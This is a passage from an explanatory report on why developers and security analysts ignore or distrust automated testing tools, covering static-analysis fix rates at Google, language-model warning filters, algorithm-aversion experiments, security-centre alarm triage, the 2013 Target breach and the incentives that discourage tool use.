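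In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers took part in a week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed 1,746 bug reports, but fixed only 640 of the problems, or 16% of those reviewed. Inattention doesn't explain the low rate, since the engineers had reviewed these warnings. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

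Google then set rules for new checks, which depend on where the warning appears:

| | Error that stops the code from compiling | Comment in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
| How hard the fix may be | Easy, and automatic if possible | May need some thought, but the warning must give guidance |
| What it may report | Only mistakes that make the code incorrect | Anything that could significantly affect code quality |

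Both types of warning must also be easy to understand. Before Google turns a check into a compiler error, the team behind the check prepares fixes for every existing case in the company's code, so developers don't start with a backlog.

The 10% limit is very demanding. To meet it in the opening example, the tool could flag only about 9 of the 9,900 sound places. According to a footnote, the first author originally chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", although it seems to suit developers.

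Google monitors the limit with two buttons in its review tool. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while developers and reviewers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, or about once for every 20 requests for a fix. These clicks don't include warnings that people silently ignore, which Google also counts as effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues don't say how many warnings the system showed, so we can't calculate the rate of effective false positives.

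Rewording a warning can stop developers from mistaking it for a false alarm, without any change to the analysis. One check concerned a function that inserts values into a text template. The function accepted only the placeholder %s, but programmers also used other placeholders that work in similar functions. About once a week, someone reported the warning as an error in the check, though it was correct every time. The reports stopped when the team explained in the message that only %s works.

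Google's rules leave out serious problems that its tools can't detect reliably. Google also relies mostly on simple checks. Facebook's engineers found that, for some types of bugs that developers fixed in 2017, more than half involved several functions. A tool that examines one function at a time would have missed those bugs. A company can raise its fix rate by reporting only easy faults, so a high rate doesn't prove that the tool finds the faults that matter most.

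Neither company ran a controlled trial, and Google changed its tools, its rules and the place where warnings appeared over several years. The reports came from people who had also worked on the tools, and companies whose attempts never succeed have less reason to publish. A company could run a better test fairly simply by choosing at random whether to show each new warning in code review or on a list the next morning, then comparing how many faults developers fixed in each group.

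### Are false positives the main cause?

*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on static analysis for security. More than two-thirds mentioned false positives, nearly twice as many as mentioned poorly presented output, the next most common complaint. Slow set-up and the effort of fixing faults by hand followed.

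Wadhams and colleagues counted how often papers mentioned each problem, not how serious it was. A paper that introduces a better warning filter will probably mention false positives in its first paragraph, even if the researchers never spoke to a developer. Many papers may also repeat findings from the same few earlier studies.

*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviews 57 studies, all of which collected data directly from practitioners. Forty-two reported problems with adopting, using or integrating tools, most commonly unclear feedback, poor fit with workflows, and inaccurate or noisy results. Forty reported organisational problems, such as too little time, too little security expertise or confusion about who was responsible. False positives are one of several leading complaints in this review. The two reviews aren't directly comparable,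 because this one also covers other work on vulnerabilities, such as installing security updates.

Some developers can't see the warnings at all. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) describes an organisation with more than 20 developers that kept its static analyser behind a firewall, and only two senior developers had access to it. Wadhams helped the organisation set up a script that copied the more serious warnings into the system where developers already tracked their work. Each entry showed the suspect code and explained the problem.

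Developers liked the new arrangement and found real faults that had been in the code for months. They disagreed about whether a later addition, which blocked changes with serious warnings, was too strict. False positives also took more effort to recognise, because developers had to read further into each entry before dismissing it.

This is weak evidence that the change lasted or made the code safer, because Wadhams had no comparison group and does not report how many faults were fixed. Google's engineers had also filed bug reports for FindBugs warnings, and many of those problems remained unfixed. Putting a warning in a familiar place makes it visible, but developers still have to think it is worth fixing.

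False positives are a major cause of ignored warnings, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main one. Developers at Facebook ignored warnings that the tool's team had already looked through, while engineers at Google reviewed thousands of warnings and fixed few. Counting only strict false positives would leave out most of the problem in both cases.

### Can language models remove the false warnings?

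Language models can now triage warnings before a developer sees them. This makes the list shorter and more precise, but the model may also discard warnings about real faults.

In the Tencent study, Du and colleagues tested several ways of using language models to filter out false positives. Simply asking a model to judge each warning worked badly. Claude Opus 4, for example, kept 83% of the true faults but removed only 26% of the false positives. The best method, from an earlier project led by Du, uses static analysis to work out the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected fault, then has a model judge whether those conditions can occur. It removed 94% to 98% of the false positives, depending on the model, but also 12% to 25% of the true faults. With every method they timed, checking a warning took less than two minutes and cost at most 12 cents.

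In the opening example, the version that lost the fewest faults would leave about 70 true reports and 30 false ones. Precision would rise from 14% to 70%, and triage time per true fault would fall from 72 minutes to about 14. The team would save about 79 hours of triage and lose about 10 faults, or roughly eight hours saved for each fault lost.

The filter would let a team that otherwise ignores the whole list find up to 70 faults, but a team that would have carefully read all 575 reports would miss 10 faults by using it.

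Some tests of such filters can't measure how many true faults the filters wrongly reject. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a filter evaluated on eight open-source projects correctly rejected 37 of 43 confirmed false positives. The sample contained no confirmed true faults, so a filter that rejected every warning would have scored 43 out of 43.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, explain why it is risky to let a model reject warnings. One example is enough to prove that a fault is real, but to dismiss a warning safely, the model has to show that no input can trigger the fault, and a convincing explanation can easily miss an input that does.

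In one example, a model-based filter and human reviewers both dismissed a warning about a real bug in Android's audio code. The code accepts a number from the user, checks that it isn't greater than 16, and then uses it to decide how many values to write into a 16-item array. An attacker can enter a very large negative number, which passes the check but turns into 17 when the program stores it in a smaller format. The program then writes past the end of the array.

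In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, the model helps to check a warning but doesn't decide whether to drop it. The model writes a small program around the suspect code, leaving the relevant inputs free to take any value their format allows. A conventional static analyser then checks whether the fault can occur. EVIDENT drops the warning only if the analyser rules the fault out and further checks find no sign that the small program excludes an important case.

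They tested it on 200 warnings from Android, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false. They also tested BugLens, an existing model-based filter, and Codex, a general coding agent, both of which leave the decision to the model. All of these results use the model GPT-5.5, and the last column assumes 10 minutes of triage per remaining warning:

| Filter | False positives removed | Real bugs removed | Warnings left | Minutes per remaining bug |
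|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 26 |
| Codex, told to avoid losing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 | 23 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 | 23 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 | 25 |

EVIDENT leaves far more warnings to read than the other filters, but the reading effort per real bug is almost the same because those filters discard real bugs along with false positives. Telling Codex to be careful also helped, as it kept seven more real bugs with one extra false positive.

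Losing none of 40 bugs doesn't prove that EVIDENT is safe. A tool that loses 7% of real bugs would still have about a 5% chance of losing none of 40. The same detector found all but one of the bugs. Li and colleagues had also developed EVIDENT's safety checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model. EVIDENT takes about ten minutes of computing time per warning, which is acceptable overnight but slow for code review.

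These filters could spare teams that already read their warnings much of the wasted triage. But the studies tested the filters on warnings that people had already labelled, so they can't show whether developers fix more faults when the list is shorter. Facebook's developers ignored a list of only 20 or 30 warnings, so a filter may achieve little unless the remaining warnings reach the right person at the right time.

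## Do people distrust automation more than its record warrants?

Developers who stop reading a tool's warnings may have judged it correctly, or they may have lost more trust in it than its errors justify. We can rarely tell which from a company's records, because nobody knows what the ignored warnings would have revealed. In experiments, psychologists know the right answers, so they can check whether people's trust is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the automation is right. People in these experiments often reject automation that performs better than they do, especially after seeing it make mistakes. In other conditions they trust it too much.

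### Statistical prediction against expert judgement

The research began with predictions about people, such as how well they would do academically or whether they would violate parole. An expert can read a person's file and make a judgment, or a clerk can enter facts from the file into a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the formulas did better (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015, *Algorithm Aversion*).

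*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts, though they were substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. But experts rarely beat the formula, and a formula costs very little to apply once built, so it can be the better choice even when the two are equally accurate.

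### What people chose after seeing the errors

Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know why people still prefer human forecasts. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read several facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted that person's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rank from the same facts.

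The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, a third saw both sets of results, and the last saw neither. Before making ten forecasts for money, everyone chose whether their own or the model's would count for all ten. Each forecast that counted earned the participant a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the truth.

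People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, so choosing their own forecasts cost them about 40 cents, or 22% of what they could have earned.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when people had to choose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole cause. In one study of the airline task, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better (p = 0.11), but it was significant in a repeat with 1,036 participants (p = 0.002).

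The researchers call this algorithm aversion: choosing a person's judgement over a more accurate algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. They argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. However, the participants' own estimates complicate this explanation. In the first study, the researchers asked how often each forecaster came within five percentiles, and we can work out the real rates from the bonuses:

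| Forecaster | Real rate | Estimate by people who had seen neither | Estimate by people who had seen both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 18% | 47% | 37% |
| The participant | 14% | 37% | 32% |

Seeing the model's errors made people's estimates of its accuracy more realistic, but they still thought it was twice as accurate as it was. They overrated themselves slightly more and learned less from their own mistakes. Even people who had seen both the model's performance and their own thought, on average, that the model was slightly more accurate, yet most of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

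A tester could make the same mistake even while judging the tool accurately. Unlike the participants, who saw both scores, the tester sees the tool's false positives but has no list of the faults they missed by hand.

### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

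In another study, with 816 people, the researchers varied how much control people had:

| Largest change allowed, in percentiles | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting a model's forecasts by up to two percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles, but almost as many people chose to use the model when allowed that adjustment as when allowed to change its forecasts by ten. The groups with some control also made more accurate forecasts, because more of their members used the model.

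More freedom to change the model's forecasts didn't always improve accuracy. In a study of the airline task with 1,040 people, some could change half of the model's forecasts by any amount. Of these, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts. But their forecasts were no more accurate on average, partly because they made large changes.

The designers of a testing tool might therefore win users by letting them adjust it slightly, although individual settings caused trouble for Google's teams using FindBugs.

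### When people preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave everyone in each experiment the same advice and varied only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Half read that the number came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged other people's guesses.

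The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people estimating a weight moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward advice from an algorithm, compared with 30% for advice from other people. At 45%, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would change the guess to 152. People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

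The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, the people who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly split.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over their own.

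Expertise also seems to matter. In another experiment, 70 professionals who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public made the same estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This evidence is limited because the accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyber attack, and they were. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

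People can prefer an algorithm and still underuse it. Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one other person or from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. Participants moved their own estimates 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the person's and all the way towards the algorithm's, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

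Experienced testers deciding whether to rely on a familiar tool meet all three conditions that lower reliance: they have seen the tool fail, they are comparing it with their own judgement, and they are experts. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect disuse among such testers, if the tool really is better than their judgement.

### False alarms and silence

Most testing tools either flag something or stay silent, so they work more like alarms than forecasts. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students searched for targets in images, with help from automated aids or from people. They explain disuse of automation by arguing that people expect it to be almost perfect, so its errors surprise them in a way that a person's errors don't.

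Even a very accurate aid may help people less than it could. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied this because people often do worse with such aids than an ideal user would. They gave people an aid that was right 93% of the time and compared their performance with several statistical models of how a person's judgment can be combined with the aid's.

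Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, an automated aid is right 93% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 24% of cases, and the aid will be right in 77% of those. Always following the aid gives 93% accuracy, while siding with it in a random half of the disagreements gives 86.5%. That is still better than working alone, so a person who follows the aid only half the time they disagree may believe it is helping and never notice the lost accuracy.

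People can trust an alarm in two ways, by acting when it sounds and by relaxing when it doesn't. False alarms mainly make them less willing to act, while missed dangers mainly make them less willing to relax. After ten false fire alarms, people may stay in their seats for the eleventh but still assume that silence means there is no fire. If a smoke detector has failed to go off during a fire, its owner will probably check the kitchen even when it is quiet. Losing one kind of trust can also weaken the other, because someone annoyed by false alarms may come to doubt the whole device.

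The earlier example of a static analyser, in which only 14% of the warnings were correct, shows why testers might end up with the wrong mixture. The tool gave no warning for 9,425 of the 10,000 places it checked, and 99.8% of those were sound. This gives users the impression that nearly all its warnings are wrong and that they can almost always trust it when it gives none.

But the absence of a warning looks so reliable only because faults are rare, and the tool still missed 20 of the 100 faults. Users also lose ten minutes to a false positive on the day it appears, but may not learn of a missed fault until somebody attacks the program. So a developer could stop reading the warnings and still treat a clean report as proof that the code is safe. Both would be mistakes if the faults are serious, since flagged code in this example is about 66 times as likely to be faulty as unflagged code.

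### Alarms in security operations centres

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, mostly by checking alarms from automated tools. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) begins with a failure at the American retailer Target. In 2013 attackers put software on Target's network to steal customers' card details. A $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, which staff in Bangalore passed on to a centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

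In hindsight, this is a clear and very costly case of disuse. It doesn't show that Target's staff were careless with alarms in general, because the story leaves out the alarms they rightly dismissed. To learn how such teams usually decide, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven centres, most of them in Britain.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Eighteen thought that a person must remain involved in detecting and analysing attacks. Estimates of precision varied widely. One practitioner reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were legitimate. The figure in the paper's title is also one person's estimate, from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives."

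Many of those alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to accept it. Some interviewees distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened. For example, a benign trigger may occur when a rule flags every computer with an outdated version of Java at a company that knowingly keeps them for old software.

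One customer sold a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The centre couldn't switch off the rule that raised these alarms, because it might also catch a real attack.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. The number is therefore a better measure of how useful the alarms are than of whether the tools detect what their makers designed them to detect. Google's count of warnings that lead to no action similarly measures usefulness. An analyst who expects the next alarm to be unimportant may have well-calibrated trust even if the tool is technically accurate.

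The analysts coped mainly by adding information that the tools lacked. They looked first at the tools they considered reliable and trusted an alarm more when several sources supported it. They also learned about their customers' businesses. One centre investigated a large flow of data to an outside company before learning that its customer had just bought that company. Another had to learn that traffic on a network in Dubai might drop on a Friday because of the local working week.

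Analysts also adjusted thresholds and wrote their own rules, which they trusted more than the ones supplied with commercial tools. This resembles the effect of control in the forecasting experiments, but the extra trust may be deserved here, because a rule written for one network can fit it better. They had particularly little respect for alarms that came without a reason, because they then had to work out what the tool had detected.

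The interviews are good evidence of how these analysts think about alarms, but they can't show that the analysts trust their tools too little. Someone would have to check a sample of the dismissed alarms to establish that. Alahmadi and colleagues found their participants through senior managers. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues concluded that false positives were not a significant problem for such centres. The studies may disagree partly because the term "false positive" is vague.

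A more recent field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), did test analysts' judgement. Twelve employees of one centre looked at real alarms from their own workplace, decided whether each indicated a security problem, and explained why. They were right 83% of the time but could hardly ever justify their decisions correctly. Whether 83% is a good score depends on the mix of alarms, because if 83% of the alarms were false, an analyst who called every alarm false would score the same.

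Analysts want their tools to give reasons, but they often can't give good reasons for their own correct decisions. An analyst who distrusts a tool may therefore be right without being able to say why, so a manager can't settle the matter by asking the analyst to explain.

Better explanations from the tools could help analysts decide when to trust them. However, *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), a paper on AI-driven security centres, points out that analysts work under time pressure and need explanations that are relevant and quick to read. Li and colleagues also caution that when language models dismiss warnings, their explanations can be convincing but wrong.

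### Accepting output that is wrong

People can also overrate automation, particularly before they have used it. In the repeat of the airline study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own still expected about 16.

The participants in the advice experiments also gave weight to an algorithm they knew almost nothing about. The advice on the photograph was only a pound off, so following it made them more accurate. But they couldn't have known that, and they might have moved just as far towards an inaccurate number with the same label. On the sanctions forecast, anyone who moved down towards 12% became less accurate.

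Testing tools can mislead people in the same way, as they did the NaNofuzz users who declared a faulty program free of bugs.

A cautious practitioner may be trying to avoid acting on false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security centres avoid letting a tool take any automatic action that could disrupt the business. Suppose that 1% of alarms are real attacks and a tool blocks whatever it flags. In 1,000 alarms, it would stop 10 attacks and interrupt 990 legitimate activities. A retailer could sensibly reject automatic blocking and still want somebody to read the alarms. Target's staff had switched off automatic deletion, which made it more important for them to respond to the alarm themselves, but their response failed.

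It can be reasonable to trust one output of a tool and distrust another. A fuzzer's crash report deserves attention because it comes with an input that anyone can rerun, although the fault may be in the harness. The absence of crashes deserves much less trust, especially if the fuzzer has reached only a fifth of the code. Asking testers in general whether they "trust fuzzing" would not distinguish between these two outputs.

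### From forecasts to rare faults

The results of the forecasting experiments may not carry over to security testing, because the researchers chose tasks on which the algorithm was better than people. Rejecting the algorithm was therefore a mistake in those experiments. Nobody has shown that static analysers are better than people at finding vulnerabilities, so a security expert who doubts one may be right.

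Participants also had to commit before they knew the answer, while testers can often check a tool's output before acting on it. A tester who can reproduce a fuzzer's crash in a minute doesn't need to trust the crash report. Trust matters more when a static-analysis warning takes ten minutes to judge, and most when testers must decide whether to spend days on a harness before there is any output to check.

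When faults are rare, it is harder to form an accurate opinion of a tool, even for someone who weighs the evidence perfectly. Two equally careful people could try the same tool for a week and reach opposite conclusions. If 14% of a static analyser's warnings are correct, there is a 22% chance that the first ten are all false. If only 1% of alarms are real attacks, there is a 37% chance that the first hundred are all false.

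Excessive distrust of a testing tool's warnings can last longer than excessive trust in them. Someone who trusts the warnings too much keeps reading them and gradually learns how many are false, while someone who gives up after ten false ones never sees the correct warnings that might have changed their mind. However, someone who assumes a system is safe because the tool reported nothing may not discover the mistake until an attack.

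Aversion of this kind better explains why people abandon tools than why they never try them. People in the experiments were generally willing to use an algorithm until they had seen it fail. Many developers of the Go projects without fuzz tests have probably never seen a fuzzer make a mistake, so lack of interest, time or expected benefit seems a likelier reason for the missing tests than lost trust.

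## Who benefits from automated findings, and who bears the cost?

A tester can have good reason not to run a tool they trust completely, because the person who does the work often isn't the one who benefits. There is good evidence that this split exists, but much less evidence about how often it stops people from automating.

### A tool that pays for the company but not for the tester

The break-even formula given earlier counts everybody's gains. To see the tester's side, we can count only the share of the extra faults' value that reaches the tester, for example as praise, a bonus or less trouble later. If *s* is that share, the tool repays the tester after *n* runs only if

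*n* × (*M* − *T* + *s* × *V*) ≥ *S*

As before, *S* is the hours of set-up, *M* the manual work each run saves, *T* the triage each run adds and *V* the value of the extra faults. In the earlier example, set-up took 40 hours, and at 18 minutes a report, triage used up all the manual work saved. Suppose the extra faults from each run are worth four hours:

| Share of the faults' value that reaches the tester | Runs until the tool repays the tester |
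|---|---|
| All | 10 |
| Half | 20 |
| A quarter | 40 |
| None | Never |

The employer gets the full value and breaks even after ten runs. A salaried tester earns the same with or without the tool, but working on it leaves less time for tasks that the manager may notice more.

Managers and colleagues may give little credit for prevention because they can't see it. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015), call security tools a preventative innovation, whose payoff tends to be "a non-event". They give the example of a fault introduced in 1991 in the X server, a widely used program that draws windows on Unix screens. The fault could have given an ordinary user full control of the machine on some systems. Developers found it about 23 years later with a free static analyser, although several older tools could have caught it. If somebody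 had used one of those tools to find and fix the fault in 1995, nobody would have known what that person had prevented.

Deadlines make the imbalance worse because the work of setting up a tool comes before any benefit. In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners about static analysis for security. One had worked at a start-up that expected developers to release features as soon as possible and gave them little opportunity to explore security options. Another recalled releasing a product quickly because users were having problems with it. The company later found fraud worth 300,000 to 400,000 in its local currency.

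### The people who find faults and the people who fix them

In many companies, a security team runs the scanner and developers fix what it reports, so the security team can add to the developers' work with almost no effort of its own. One developer told Ami and colleagues about extreme pressure to get past the scanner, because the security team would not otherwise approve the software. The same developer described working late into the night to clear the red flags. Another said that one member of a six-person team would try to evade the checks.

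Most interviewees thought company rules and code review would stop such evasion from doing serious harm. But evasion is predictable when developers can satisfy the security team by making a warning disappear.

Open-source projects have a similar problem. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that finding more vulnerabilities increases the burden on maintainers, who have to keep their harnesses working and develop the fixes. Kilian and Ingram work at Google, whose OSS-Fuzz service produces many of these findings. Users of the software get most of the benefit, while the maintainers doing this work may be volunteers.

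Reporting a fault that a tool missed could help all the vendor's customers, but the person who reports it has to do extra work. Interviewees told Ami and colleagues that they would need permission to share the code, or would have to build a small example and then argue with the vendor. One had reported missed faults and couldn't recall anything happening afterwards. Another said the team had orders not to report problems on its own, in case this brought more pressure. Tools may therefore improve more slowly than they would if customers reported the missed faults they knew about.

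### When finding a fault creates a duty

A company that doesn't know about a fault can release its product on time, but once a tool reports it, the company may have to delay the release, tell its customers or explain later why it did nothing. One of Ami and colleagues' interviewees worked on vehicle-tracking software for a government client that required security certificates. If the security team found a vulnerability the day before a release, the company had to block the release until developers fixed it.

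When customers bear part of the losses from a fault, it can be cheaper for a company not to look for it. Suppose that repairing a fault before release would cost €50,000, including the delay. If nobody looks for it, there is a 3% chance that attackers will find it and cause losses of €1 million for the company and €2 million for its customers. The company's expected loss from not looking is €30,000, less than the cost of the repair. The combined expected loss for the company and its customers is €90,000, so looking would be worthwhile if the company had to bear all of it.

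The incentive exists, but no interviewee described a company that avoided testing because of it. Most said they fixed known vulnerabilities before release, whatever the deadline. People may be reluctant to admit otherwise to a researcher, and a decision not to test leaves little evidence.

### Blame and the Target breach

When a tool blocks legitimate work, people notice immediately and know which tool to blame. A missed attack may not be discovered for months, if ever, and by then it can be hard to tell whose decision let it through. Target's reported decision to switch off automatic deletion before its 2013 breach could be an example of this asymmetry.

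The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from media reports and published expert analyses, before Target had finished its own forensic investigation. Its statements therefore rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Target receives a certificate of compliance with the card industry's security standard | Testimony by Target's finance chief |
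| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server | Press account |
| 30 November | Attackers install software for moving stolen data out of the network | Analysis by a security company |
| 30 November | The detection system, made by FireEye, sends its first urgent alerts | Press account |
| 2 December | Stolen data starts to leave the network | Analysis by another security company |
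| 2–3 December | Attackers update their software twice and FireEye sends more alerts | Security company for the updates, press for the alerts |
| 12 December | The Justice Department contacts Target | Testimony by Target |
| 19 December | Target confirms the theft of data from about 40 million payment cards | Company statement |

Target also confirmed in January 2014 that the attackers had taken other personal information on up to 70 million customers. The theft, its approximate size and the Justice Department's warning are well established. Target's officials testified that they didn't know about the breach until that warning.

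Bloomberg Businessweek reported that FireEye sent an alert each time the attackers installed the software that moved the data, and that Target's security team neither reacted nor allowed FireEye to delete the software automatically. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary". FireEye also reportedly identified which outside servers would receive the data. If all this is right, Target had about two days to act before any data left.

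The Senate Commerce Committee repeated this account without independently confirming it, and wrote only that Target "appears to have failed to respond". It did not name anyone who saw the alerts or include the detail from Alahmadi and colleagues that staff in Bangalore passed an alarm to Minneapolis. The officials' testimony is compatible with the press account, because analysts could have seen the alerts without telling senior managers. The committee's staff suggested that analysts might have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but they had no figures on how often it did.

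The committee also doesn't explain why automatic deletion was off. Fear of blame is a plausible reason. The alerts reportedly began on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, during one of the busiest US shopping weekends of the year, when wrongly deleting a file the tills needed could have stopped sales.

A manager could reasonably leave automatic deletion of suspicious files turned off even if turning it on would save the company money. Suppose the tool would wrongly delete an important file once a year, causing an outage that cost $200,000, and would stop one breach like Target's every 50 years. Target had reported $248 million in breach costs by the time beSpacific, a legal research site, published a summary. Stopping a breach of that size every 50 years would save about $5 million a year on average, 25 times the annual cost of the outages. But a manager who stayed for four years could expect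 to be blamed for about four outages, with only an 8% chance that the tool would stop a breach in that time. Even if it did, the manager might get no credit, because nobody would know what the deleted file would have done.

The conclusion depends on the cost of an outage. If one wrong deletion a year costs more than $5 million, the company should switch the function off too. Target may have made this calculation and been unlucky, but that would not explain why nobody acted on the alerts.

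The interviews by Ami and colleagues give mixed evidence about how practitioners weigh the two kinds of error. Nearly all their interviewees said they would rather deal with many false positives than miss a real fault. One, who worked on car sensors, had seen a fault cost the company a couple of million after management decided not to run its two static analysers on a minor fix. But the interviewees were talking about reports that waste a developer's time, not tools that stop sales. Several also said they rarely learned what their tools had missed, and one explained that "no one ever reports about false negatives".

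### Does the credit go to people who work by hand?

Testers may also avoid automation if colleagues and customers admire a clever attack more than a well-maintained fuzzer. One of Ami and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on an open-source web server, said of the project's best vulnerability reports that "they're not found by tools, they're found by people". The more serious issues generally came from such reports, so people may get more credit because they find more serious faults rather than because of a prejudice against tools.

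Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google changed its programmes in 2026, after a surge in AI-generated reports, to reward quality over quantity and encourage human insight. But Google has also made automated evidence more useful to people who submit reports. According to CSO Online (2026), its programme for open-source software now requires stronger proof for some categories of report, such as a failure reproduced in OSS-Fuzz or a fix that the project has accepted.

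In the survey by Witschey and colleagues, developers who used security tools were more likely to say that users of such tools had more prestige in their organisation. We would expect the opposite if people got less credit for using automation. However, the survey covered ordinary developers, and specialists who break into systems for a living may have different values. For now, loss of credit is the least well supported of the possible incentives against automation.

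### What predicts whether developers use security tools

Witschey and colleagues had earlier interviewed 42 professional developers about why they did or didn't use security tools. All the interviewees whose employers required the tools said they used them. Some others used no security tools and thought security was unimportant because only trusted users had access to their software. Developers who often dealt with security experts felt more personally responsible for security.

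The researchers then turned these and other possible influences into survey statements. They surveyed developers at 14 companies, where 130 of the 194 people who answered the question about use said they never or almost never used security tools. To reach more users, they also surveyed five mailing lists for tool users, where only 2 of 61 people were non-users.

Thirty-nine statements predicted use. Witschey and colleagues give each one an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of using tools rise when a developer agrees one step more strongly, for example by choosing "strongly agree" instead of "agree". The last column of this table applies the ratio to a developer who starts with a one-in-three chance of using security tools:

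| Statement, shortened | Odds ratio | Chance after one step |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 69% |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 | 69% |
| They are, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 | 66% |
| People who use them have more prestige here | 3.16 | 61% |
| My superiors reward me for writing secure software | 1.84 | 48% |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 | 43% |

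The expectations of colleagues and managers seem to influence tool use more than the importance of the product's security does. An instruction to use tools also predicts use much better than a reward for secure software does. That makes sense if a manager can easily see whether somebody runs a scanner, but not how many vulnerabilities that person avoided.

The odds ratios don't prove that any of these factors causes tool use. Somebody who already uses a scanner will probably notice colleagues doing the same. Combining the samples also created a selection effect. Nearly half the users came from the mailing lists, while 130 of the 132 non-users came from the companies, so any difference between mailing-list members and company employees can look like a cause of tool use. When the researchers put all 39 statements into one model, having seen others use tools remained the strongest predictor,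 but superiors' expectations and the importance of security dropped out.

The survey also counted people as frequent users if a tool automatically analysed their code, whether or not they read the results. An instruction from management may therefore get a tool running without getting anyone to act on its findings.

### Choosing a tool without testing it

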